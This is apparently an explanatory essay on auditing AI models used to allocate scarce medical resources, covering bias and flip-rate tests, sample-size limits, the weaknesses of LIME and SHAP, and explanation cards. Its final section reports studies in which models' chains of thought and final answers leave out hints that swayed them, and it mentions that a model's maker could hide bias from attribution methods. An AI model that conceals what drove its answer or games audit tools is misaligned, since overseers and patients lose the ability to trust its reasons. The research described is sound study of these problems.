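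If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all 16 would be right only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. The models did better than this partly because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Repeating a question can't expose that kind of error, because the answers are consistent.

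These error rates don't apply directly to a hospital, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had already failed, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But the arithmetic applies to any task a model repeats many times. If a model has a single-try score of 97%, a ward that asked it for 100 decisions would expect three mistakes.

### Asking the question the hospital will ask

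Murray and colleagues gave the models two tasks, and an auditor who used only one of them could have reached the wrong conclusion. In the first, the model chose one candidate for each kidney. Women made up 96 of the 300 candidates, and Gemini chose a woman in 98 of 300 trials, which looks proportionate. In the second, the model ranked all 15 candidates. Murray and colleagues scored the rankings with the Borda method from voting theory, which gives 14 points for first place, 13 for second and so on down to 0. Women averaged 7.64 points and men 6.71, so Gemini ranked women almost one place higher on average. Places below first matter in transplantation because candidates receive offers in order.

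The models also responded very differently to the same change in the records. Murray and colleagues removed blood type, height and weight, on which every candidate was already compatible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then chose a white candidate in 49 of 300 trials, down from 121, while Gemini's count rose from 81 to 142. Twenty kidneys are too few to show how either model would treat a national waiting list, but the result is a good reason not to rely on an audit of a different model, or of the same model with different inputs.

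Changing a model's instructions can also change its flip rate. When Young and Matthews told the models to ignore age, gender, race and name, GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and its flips now tended to rate the man as less urgent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's flip rate from 12.0% to 57.5%. A hospital should therefore repeat its audit if it later adds even a well-meant sentence to the instructions.

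Even the standard of fairness can depend on how someone puts the question. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with 150 people who imagined themselves as one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to you and your share is worth $73. Your share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, which is $59. But if another pirate holds the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, worth $101 to you, the division is not envy-free, because you would rather have that pirate's share.

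Each person answered ten questions, and each model answered the same questions in the same order, giving about 1,500 matched answers per model. Agreement with people ranged from 55% for DeepSeek-R1 to 67% for Phi-4, a far smaller model. No model could have reached 100%, because people gave different answers to the same question. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always accepts it will score 75% on that question. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people mostly agreed with each other, and lower in the contested cases, where someone might actually want advice.

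Han and colleagues varied the question as well as the shares. People said yes 73% of the time when asked whether their share was acceptable, but kept it only 31% of the time when asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 25% to 46%.

The written reasoning of three of the models also changed with the question. If a model saw only its own share, it usually checked whether the share was proportional. If it saw every share and how much the other pirates valued them, and had to say whether its own was acceptable, it usually checked for envy. If it had to decide whether to swap, it mostly considered its own gain. When the division was envy-free, however, the models tended to mention envy however Han and colleagues put the question. This evidence depends on written reasoning, which may not be what produced the answers. The models were also judging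 their own shares of an imaginary treasure, which is a different task from dividing ventilators among patients. But a hospital could easily make the same kind of change without noticing, by asking "Is it acceptable to refuse B?" in one version of its form and "Should B and C change places?" in the next.

### Opinions and decisions

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, show why it is risky for a hospital to predict a model's decisions from the moral views the model states. They gave 12 models cases from an earlier study of people, testing some of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In these cases, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that one has a habit that can damage the kidneys, such as smoking or heavy drinking.

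When asked whether that patient was responsible for the habit, the models averaged 4.43 on a five-point scale and people averaged 4.42. Their decisions differed much more in a related set of cases where someone had to allocate the kidney. There, 67.6% of people gave it to the patient without the habit, while the models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials. An auditor who had seen only the responsibility ratings would have expected similar decisions. The models also rated deciding on the basis of the habit as more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people.

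Hosseini and colleagues then tested whether this preference depended on their method. With five of the models, they replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance", and the models still chose the random option at least 73% of the time. When they asked each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices across all the models fell from 83% to 64%. So the preference is real, but the surrounding conversation had strengthened it.

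It also seems specific to this sort of case. Hosseini and colleagues discuss earlier work by Dickerson and colleagues, who found that models rarely chose a coin flip when kidney patients differed in age, general health or number of dependants. Someone who read only one of these studies would be confident but mistaken about how a language model chooses between two patients who need the same kidney. Neither study can show whether the models or the people were right, because that is a value judgement.

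### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor draws 300 cases at random from a hospital's records and the model makes no mistakes. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of 300 clean results in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a model fails 1% of the time, it has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure. That chance is even smaller at higher failure rates, so an auditor who sees 300 clean tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

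The limit holds only if the cases are drawn independently and at random from those the model will face. Repeating a case helps the auditor measure noise but doesn't add a new case. The 300 trials in the kidney tests involved only 20 kidneys, and 20 results without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Somebody must also be able to recognise a failure. That is possible with a misread blood type, but with a ranking of claims the auditor can only look for departures from a written policy or for rankings that change with facts that should not matter.

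An upper limit on a model's overall failure rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients are on dialysis and the model fails half of them but nobody else. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of passing 300 random tests without a failure. The sample would probably include only about three dialysis patients. The auditor can address this by testing a few hundred dialysis patients separately, but must first think to check that group.

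Testing every possible case is out of reach. If a record consisted of just 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different patient profiles. A computer could run all of them through a model. But an allocation decision compares patients, and the number of pairs of different profiles is

1,048,576 × 1,048,575 ÷ 2 ≈ 550 billion

The test would take about 17 years at a thousand pairs a second. For groups of five patients, as in the ward, there are more than 10²⁸ possibilities. Real records contain far more than 20 facts, most of them in free text.

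An auditor who knows a model's structure doesn't need to test every input. The auditor could work out the whole of the small risk score from earlier with four tests, one with none of its three facts present and one with each fact alone, because the score is known to add the points for each fact. A language model isn't guaranteed to combine facts in such a simple way, so the auditor can't assume that a few tests will show how it treats every case.

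There is evidence that the facts interact. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) made 12 versions of each emergency patient, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. On average, Claude 3 Sonnet rated Asian women 0.45 of a level more urgent than Asian men, but the difference between white women and white men was only 0.10. An auditor who tested sex only on white patients would have missed most of the effect.

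A model can also fail on a case that closely resembles one it got right in testing. Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group of four variants, it usually made them all on one variant and got the other three right on every try. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 answers to that variant were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 answers to the other three.

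### Why a crisis changes the result

A hospital's past records mostly come from ordinary days, when it has enough ventilators. Shortages come with events like a new virus or an earthquake, which bring in large numbers of patients with conditions that used to be rare. These patients may be sicker and arrive all at once, with hurried notes and missing blood tests. Scarcity also forces doctors to choose between patients. On an ordinary day, B and C would both get ventilators, so the records contain no decision between them.

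A change in the mix of patients can raise a model's failure rate even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might fail 0.1% of ordinary patients and 20% of patients with crush injuries, who normally make up one in 200 patients.

| | Share of patients with crush injuries | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After an earthquake | 40% | 8% |

In an ordinary month, this model would have a 55% chance of passing 300 random tests without a mistake. If it passed, the auditor would report a failure rate of no more than about 1%, which would be correct for that month. After the earthquake, the model would fail about one patient in 12. Something similar may explain SOFA's poor predictions for patients with COVID-19.

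Lee and colleagues tested a milder change. On records from one Korean hospital, they compared language models with simpler models trained on records from another. The language model agreed with a panel of experts on 52% of patients without examples, and on 72% when given 40 similar past cases. A standard statistical model agreed on 47%. This suggests that language models may perform better than older methods when the patients change. But both hospitals were urban teaching hospitals on ordinary days, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform after an earthquake.

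An auditor can prepare for a change in the mix of patients by testing each type of patient separately. Young and Matthews did this by balancing their cases across urgency levels and eight types of complaint. About 17% of their patients were at the most urgent level, compared with 6% at the hospital, so their overall flip rates aren't the rates to expect there on an ordinary day. But a hospital with separate rates for each group could recalculate the total as soon as the mix changed. This works only for types of patient that someone thought to include, which rules out new diseases.

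The model may change too. Before Kelly and colleagues could run their final tests, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If a hospital's supplier did the same, the audit would describe a model the hospital no longer used.

### What a flip leaves unexplained

If the auditor repeats the earlier test of B's age often enough to rule out noise, and B nearly always moves from last place to second, then age matters in B's case. The same test on a thousand similar records would show how often it matters. B's daughter would have a true answer to one of her questions, and the hospital would have grounds to investigate.

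But the flip doesn't show why age matters, because any of three explanations would move B up the list. The model may use age to predict who will survive on a ventilator. It may be giving weight to the years each patient has left, which is a value judgement and might break the hospital's policy. Or it may have learned from its training texts to describe older patients as poor candidates.

To narrow this down further, the auditor could write into every record that doctors expect the same chance of survival at either age. If B still moved, a difference in predicted survival would be a less likely explanation, although the model might have ignored the statement. Hosseini and colleagues did this in their allocation cases, where a doctor says that both patients have the same life expectancy and prospects of recovery.

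The pattern of results can suggest a reason for a model's ranking, but that reason still has to be tested. For one of the kidneys, Murray and colleagues noticed that the top two candidates in every model's ranking lived close to the donor, and they suggested that Claude and Gemini may rely heavily on distance. That is a sensible guess, but those two candidates also differed from the rest in many other ways. To test it, someone would have to move the same candidates to a distant state and run the ranking again.

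Each such test can rule out an explanation that somebody has thought of. If the model put B last because the notes mention a care home, the auditor would find out only if they thought to test the model with those words deleted.

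## What feature attribution methods show

Feature attribution gives every input fact a number for how much it contributed to the output, including facts that an auditor might not think to change. For patient B, a chart might show −30 for age, −8 for the words "care home" and +5 for healthy kidneys. An auditor can use the two best-known methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), with only the ability to submit cases, as in a behavioural audit.

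### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes how it works on text:

1. Split the record into parts, such as words.
2. Make several hundred copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on each copy and note the output, such as the probability that it gives B a ventilator.
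4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Find the sum that best matches the outputs:

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if the copy keeps that part and 0 if it doesn't. The φs after the first are the attributions. If the φ for "care home" is −0.08, the formula subtracts eight percentage points from B's probability when those words are present. The attributions describe the model only as far as the formula matches it.

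### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP uses an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, about how to divide the winnings of a group of players who cooperate. Here the facts are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Imagine adding the facts to an empty record one at a time and noting how much the output changes as each one joins. A fact's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order:

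φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

There are n facts, and S is any set of them that leaves out fact i. v(S) is the output when only the facts in S are present, so the last bracket is the change in output when fact i is added. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley values of all the facts add up to the output for the full record minus the output for the empty one.

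With 20 facts there are over a million sets to try, so most users estimate the values from a sample. The KernelSHAP version fits the same kind of sum as LIME but gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all the facts or almost none. With ten facts, a copy that lacks one of them counts 70 times as much as a copy that lacks five. Delaunay used up to 512 copies per explanation, enough to try every set only if there are nine facts or fewer.

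### What it means for a fact to be absent

A risk formula can't run without an age, so "removing" age means replacing it with another value. The attributions depend on these replacement values, which make up the baseline.

The small risk score from earlier shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It gives 2 points for age over 65, 3 for low blood oxygen and 1 for kidney disease, so a patient over 65 with low oxygen and healthy kidneys scores 5. The baseline could be a patient with none of the three, or it could be the hospital's patients as a whole. If 50% of those patients are over 65, 40% have low oxygen and 20% have kidney disease, their average score is 2.4.

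| Fact about the patient | Shapley value against a patient with none of the three | Shapley value against the average patient |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 2 | 1 |
| Low blood oxygen | 3 | 1.8 |
| Healthy kidneys | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 5 | 2.6 |

Both columns are correct, but they answer different questions because each compares the patient with a different baseline. If B's daughter asks why B came last, she may want a comparison with C, who got a ventilator. A chart that compares B with the average patient won't give her that.

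SHAP usually replaces the facts it leaves out with values from other patients. This can create people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old who has smoked for forty years, and the attributions then depend partly on how the model treats them. With text, the user can delete a word or replace it with a placeholder. Deletion usually leaves more natural text, but it can also change the facts, as when deleting "no" turns "no kidney disease" into a diagnosis.

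### Two models with the same attributions

Even with an agreed baseline, Shapley values can hide what someone most wants to know about a model. For example, two models might score patients for a ventilator using two signs, low blood oxygen and rapid breathing, with a patient who has neither as the baseline. Model F gives 10 points to a patient with both signs and 0 to everyone else. Model G gives 5 points for each sign. A patient with both scores 10 in either model, and each sign gets a Shapley value of 5, so the values don't show whether a patient with only one sign would get any priority.

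In model F, the first fact included adds nothing and the second adds 10. Each fact comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5. In model G, each fact adds 5 in both orders, so its Shapley value is also 5. A nurse then discovers that the low oxygen reading was a mistake.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of low oxygen | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley value of rapid breathing | 5 | 5 |
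| Priority with both facts | 10 | 10 |
| Priority without low oxygen | 0 | 5 |
| Gets a ventilator if the cut-off is 4 | No | Yes |

The charts for the two models are identical, so they can't show whether the mistake matters. Rerunning the model with the correct reading would settle it.

A third model could give 10 for either fact or both. Its Shapley values are again 5 and 5, but removing one fact changes nothing. An extra number, the interaction, tells the three models apart:

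interaction = v(both) − v(oxygen only) − v(breathing only) + v(neither)

This comes to 10 for model F, 0 for model G and −10 for the third. Some versions of SHAP report interactions, but 20 facts form 190 pairs, and larger groups can interact too, so a chart with all of them would be hard to read.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result. Models F and G illustrate it but fall outside it, since it concerns facts that can take many values, such as age. Three further conditions apply:

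- The baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about. If the question is what would happen to B between the ages of 66 and 76, a single baseline patient aged 60 is enough.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually qualify.
- The attributions add up to the gap between the patient's output and the baseline average. Also, if a model is just a sum of separate terms, one for each fact, each attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP has both properties, which its users often count as strengths.

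Suppose someone looks at the attribution for B's age and guesses whether B's priority would rise or fall if B were slightly older. Whatever method they use to turn the attribution into a guess,

lowest success rate when priority rises + lowest success rate when it falls ≤ 1

The lowest success rate is the rate for the least favourable model in the family. A coin toss already reaches this limit (0.5 + 0.5 = 1), as does always guessing "rises" (1 + 0 = 1).

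The reason is easiest to see in a model that uses only age, where the attribution is B's score minus the average score in the baseline. Two such models could both give B a score of 5, but one gives slightly older patients a little more and the other gives them a little less. If the scores of much younger patients bring both averages to 3, the attribution is +2 in both models. If they bring both averages to 5, the attribution is 0, although B's score would still change if B were slightly older.

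People do read a value near zero as proof that a fact doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that used near-zero Shapley values to conclude that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival result. Entry criteria determine who can get an experimental treatment, so choosing them is close to making an allocation decision. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone couldn't establish the study's conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

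A guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, all standard, with ten neural networks for each. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. A user can't know in advance whether an attribution will be much more reliable than a guess.

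An alternative to feature attribution is to audit the model's behaviour directly by running it many times. If the question is stated exactly, such an audit can guarantee how reliable its answer is. For ten facts, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect at least 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the facts change by 5%, with no false alarms. The method requires a known limit on how sharply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of facts.

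### Correlated facts and retrained models

Attributions can also change when a developer trains the same kind of model again, because the new model may be an equally accurate one from the Rashomon set that relies on different facts. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this limits any ranking of facts by importance. They checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. No ranking can have all of these properties when facts are correlated, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together:

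- faithful: it puts the facts in the order of their importance in the model it explains
- stable: it stays the same if the developer retrains the model
- complete: it puts every pair of facts in order, with no ties

The proof uses two correlated facts, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. One trained model relies more on income, and another, equally good, relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income, and a stable ranking then puts income first for both models. But a faithful ranking of the second model puts the ratio first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

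The argument assumes that training can produce models that rank the same two facts in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that this happens when the two facts are interchangeable as predictors and training involves some randomness. Correlation alone isn't enough. In data on 32,581 loans, they found three correlated pairs of facts, but one fact in each pair was clearly more important and the order never changed.

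To see how common the problem is, researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random numbers used in training. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Six of the nine datasets related to health care had such a pair.

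Their credit example shows why this could matter to the person a decision is about. US lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons, and a lender might take these from SHAP. If income and debt ratio were interchangeable, each would come first in about half of the retrained models. That is the worst case, and in a simulation by Caraker and colleagues the two swapped places only 8% of the time. But in another simulation, which treated salary, bonus and other kinds of income as separate facts, the top reason for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

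The letter could still be accurate about the model that refused the applicant, since that model's ranking doesn't change until the lender replaces it. But it would be a mistake to treat the reason as a finding about the applicant or about credit risk in general. Similarly, a hospital that retrains its model every year might give two similar patients different main reasons from one year to the next, even if the model's predictions had hardly changed.

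Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to train many models and average their attributions. Interchangeable facts then come out roughly equal, and the report can call them tied. In one simulation, averaging 25 models cut reversals from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. The number of models needed to keep reversals to 5% is about

2.71 × (noise ÷ gap)²

The gap is the average difference in importance between the two facts, and the noise is how much that difference varies from one model to the next. Three models are enough if the gap equals the noise, but it takes about 120 if the gap is only 0.15 times the noise.

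Averaging adds to the cost of training and leaves out some of what people want from an explanation. It doesn't show which of two tied facts mattered more, and it describes 25 models when only one of them made the decision. No hospital could use it on a general language model, because none could afford to train one 25 times.

### A test against known importances

An attribution's accuracy is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, avoided this problem by explaining a model they could already read. They trained it on a US health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. The model adds up a separate contribution from each fact and from some pairs of facts, so they could calculate exactly how important each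 one was overall. They then applied KernelSHAP and LIME as if the model were a black box.

Kendall's τ measures how closely each method's ranking matches the true one, from −1 if the order is reversed to 1 if it is identical. KernelSHAP scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, which correspond to putting about 86% and 94% of pairs of facts in the right order. LIME stayed at about 0.626, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it used. The ten facts LIME ranked highest included only about six of the true top ten.

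The test favours SHAP because the model is close to a simple sum. LIME may have done worse partly because it measures a slightly different kind of importance. The test also concerns importance across the whole survey, so it doesn't show how well either method explains one person's result, which is what a decision subject would want. Still, LIME got a good deal wrong under conditions that were about as easy as possible for an explanation method.

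The readable model was also about as accurate as the nine other models in the study, including large neural networks. This fits Rudin's argument for interpretable models. On data like these, a hospital could know each feature's exact importance instead of estimating it.

### Long answers and short ones

The model in the ward writes text, which makes attribution both slower and harder to define. SHAP divides a numerical output among the input features, so it can't be applied directly to a paragraph of reasons. One method removes words from the input and compares the meaning of the new text with that of the original. But "B and C should get the ventilators" is very similar to "E and C should get the ventilators", even though a different patient gets a ventilator. The text may also change from one run to the next even if the record hasn't changed.

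The method is slow because the model has to write a new answer for every altered copy. In Delaunay's timings, a small language model typically took 18 to 29 seconds to answer with a chain of thought. At that speed, 512 copies would take two and a half to four hours.

Compact decision models make attribution practical. Such a model takes a record and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. In Delaunay's example, the model sorts a triage note into immediate, urgent or non-urgent, and SHAP can work directly on the probability of "immediate". On a single graphics card, a full explanation with 512 copies took between 13 and 54 seconds for five of the models, and nearly five minutes for another. Two general language models restricted to a one-letter answer took 71 and 135 seconds, so much of the time saved comes from asking for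 a short answer.

Feature attribution would suit the design in which a language model extracts facts and a published rule makes the decision. If the model answers that a patient has kidney disease, the clinician could see which words affected that answer and compare them with the passage the model quoted. The hospital would have to generate these explanations from the same prompts it uses in practice, because combining questions can change the answers. When Delaunay put two questions in one request instead of asking them separately, one model changed 15% of its answers.

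A fast explanation can still match the model poorly, though. On one yes-or-no task, KernelSHAP's sum typically accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the model's probabilities across the altered copies. When Delaunay switched to log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities close to 0 and 1, the sum accounted for about a third of the variation, but the switch didn't consistently help on natural text. When Delaunay planted rules in the questions, log-odds made it easier to detect that either of two words was enough for a decision, but harder to detect that both were necessary, which is how model F works.

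Long records add another difficulty. If the five patients' notes contain 1,000 words in total, 512 copies are too few to determine a separate number for each word in the sum. The hospital could treat each sentence as one part, but then it wouldn't learn which word in the sentence mattered.

### Attributions as leads

The best defence of attribution is that it can help people find errors even when it can't explain a decision. Suppose a model that reads X-rays has learned to recognise a hospital's watermark. An attribution chart that gave the watermark a high score would prompt an engineer to cover the watermark and run the image again. The engineer's conclusion would rest on the new result, and the chart would only have suggested where to look. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging among the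 common uses of these methods.

Feature attribution partly makes up for the main weakness of a behavioural audit, which is that auditors test only the factors they think of. An auditor who never thought of care homes might see a large negative number beside the words "care home", delete them and find that B moves up the list. If the attribution is misleading, the auditor loses only the time it takes to run the test.

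A low number is more dangerous, because the auditor may then skip a test that would have found a problem. A model's maker could even produce a low number on purpose. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered records, which often look unnatural, and Delaunay cites earlier work showing that exploiting this can hide a model's bias from both methods. So an auditor can reasonably use attributions to decide which tests to add, but not which to skip.

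### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also provide an "explanation card" stating what the reader can conclude from it. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old patient, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, or that predicted risk rises with age in general.

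The first conclusion holds only if SHAP values are stable among similar patients. The other two hold only if the model is close to additive, meaning its output is nearly a sum of separate terms, one for each fact. Model G is additive and model F isn't. In one example from Günther and colleagues, the SHAP values for age rose from younger to older patients, but raising the age of one of those patients lowered the predicted risk. The SHAP values of the other facts also changed with age, which the chart for age didn't show.

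To make the card, the provider finds the 50 most similar patients and plots their SHAP values for age. The provider then changes each patient's age, runs the model again and draws a band around the changes in predicted risk. If the band is narrow, the doctor can use the chart to estimate how a different age would change the predicted risk. If it is wide, the provider adds a warning to the card that the chart doesn't show this effect.

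The advice on a second card, for a refused loan applicant, is to open a savings account and put in at least 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old). According to the card, this advice holds as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the result. Without these conditions, the applicant would have to guess which other changes were safe.

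With cards, the provider interprets the output instead of the reader, and the provider can run the model as often as necessary. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give users the information they need to interpret the output, starting in December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Günther and colleagues suggest cards as one way to comply, but they have not yet tested whether cards prevent misreadings, and the doctor's card is fairly technical. Its most useful part may be the band, which comes from changing a fact and running the model again, so a provider could show it to the doctor without any SHAP values.

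The cards are also designed for tables of facts, where the meaning of "the 50 most similar patients" is fairly clear. For a model that reads five sets of free-text notes and compares the patients with each other, the provider would first have to decide what counts as a similar case.

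## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Unlike a points score or an attribution chart, a language model can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences. These reasons appear in the chain of thought, which comes before the answer and often runs to hundreds of words, and in the explanation for the user, which comes with the answer. In the ward, that explanation is the two sentences about patients E, C and B. Nothing in the way a language model writes text guarantees that these reasons produced the ranking.

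### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers first tested whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by planting hints in questions. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway a model without appearing in its chain of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

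Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Hints in the text made a model switch to the wrong answer 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases. That rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models. The rate was 79% for hints from a stolen answer key and 54% for hints that gave a professor's opinion. That difference could matter in a hospital, where a patient's notes often contain a senior doctor's opinion.

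These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of hints in Young's test, about twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. When Young scored the same texts a different way, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%.

Young also counted keywords and found that about 87% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the admission. A simpler explanation may be that the models had to select an option, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for reasons. Either way, someone who read only the answer would usually have missed the hint.

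### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Planted hints reveal one kind of omission, and the test becomes less useful as models get better at ignoring hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a different idea: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has five steps:

1. Give the model a case, and record its answer and explanation.
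2. Pick a similar case as the counterfactual.
3. Show an observer both cases and the model's answer to the first, and ask for a prediction of its answer to the second.
4. Ask for the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. Run the model on the second case and check both predictions.

The result is the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

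If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the NSG is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30. The observer was wrong in 20 cases out of 100 without explanations and in 14 with them, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. Dividing by the original error rate accounts for how much room there was to improve, so the same six-point rise from 0.60 would give an NSG of only 0.15.

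Mayne and colleagues ran the test in January 2026 on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. In six of the seven datasets, the model predicts something about a person, such as heart disease, diabetes or income. The paired cases are real records that differ in one or two facts. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five language models served as observers.

Explanations helped observers for every model, with an average NSG between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%, but they still got nearly one case in five wrong.

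One pair of cases shows how an explanation can help observers predict a model's answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude cited a low salary and a junior post for someone of her age and education. In the second case, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted the model's second answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

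To test whether this holds in general, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family (a line of related models).

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
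| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped observers more than another model's did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know some things about themselves that an outsider doesn't. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation. The observers apparently learned mostly how a capable model would tend to justify that answer, and only a little that was specific to the model that gave it.

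For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also found that the explanations for the user had a higher NSG than the chains of thought. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722, and the instructions had asked for the most important factors. Together with Young's counts, this suggests that the chain of thought is more likely to contain the real reason, but that asking for a short explanation makes the main reason easier to find.

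### When the answer changes

An average gain can obscure the results in the cases that matter most to a decision subject. Without an explanation, the observers expected too many changes. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted different answers 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning that a small difference between cases would not change the model's answer.

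*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the same datasets to test the chains of thought of three small models. In pairs where the model's answer did change, reading the chain of thought lowered the observers' accuracy by two to three percentage points. For example, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, which was low for one and medium for the other. The model answered "no" for the first patient, playing down genetic risk and treating blood glucose as the main factor. All three observers therefore expected "no" for the second patient, but the model answered "yes".

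B's daughter wants to know what would have changed the decision, so these are the cases she would care about. The finding may not hold for larger models or for explanations written for users. But a text arguing for an answer can easily make it seem more secure than it is.

### Misleading explanations and a moral dilemma

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate was about 6% to 8% for the leading models, including 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2, and 13% to 15% for the smallest models. The definition doesn't require the observers to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one.

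The clearest example is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can continue into a concrete barrier, which will kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. The two groups have the same mix of jobs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude cited a "principle of not taking active measures" that harm people, and GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When Mayne and colleagues put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, both models chose to swerve.

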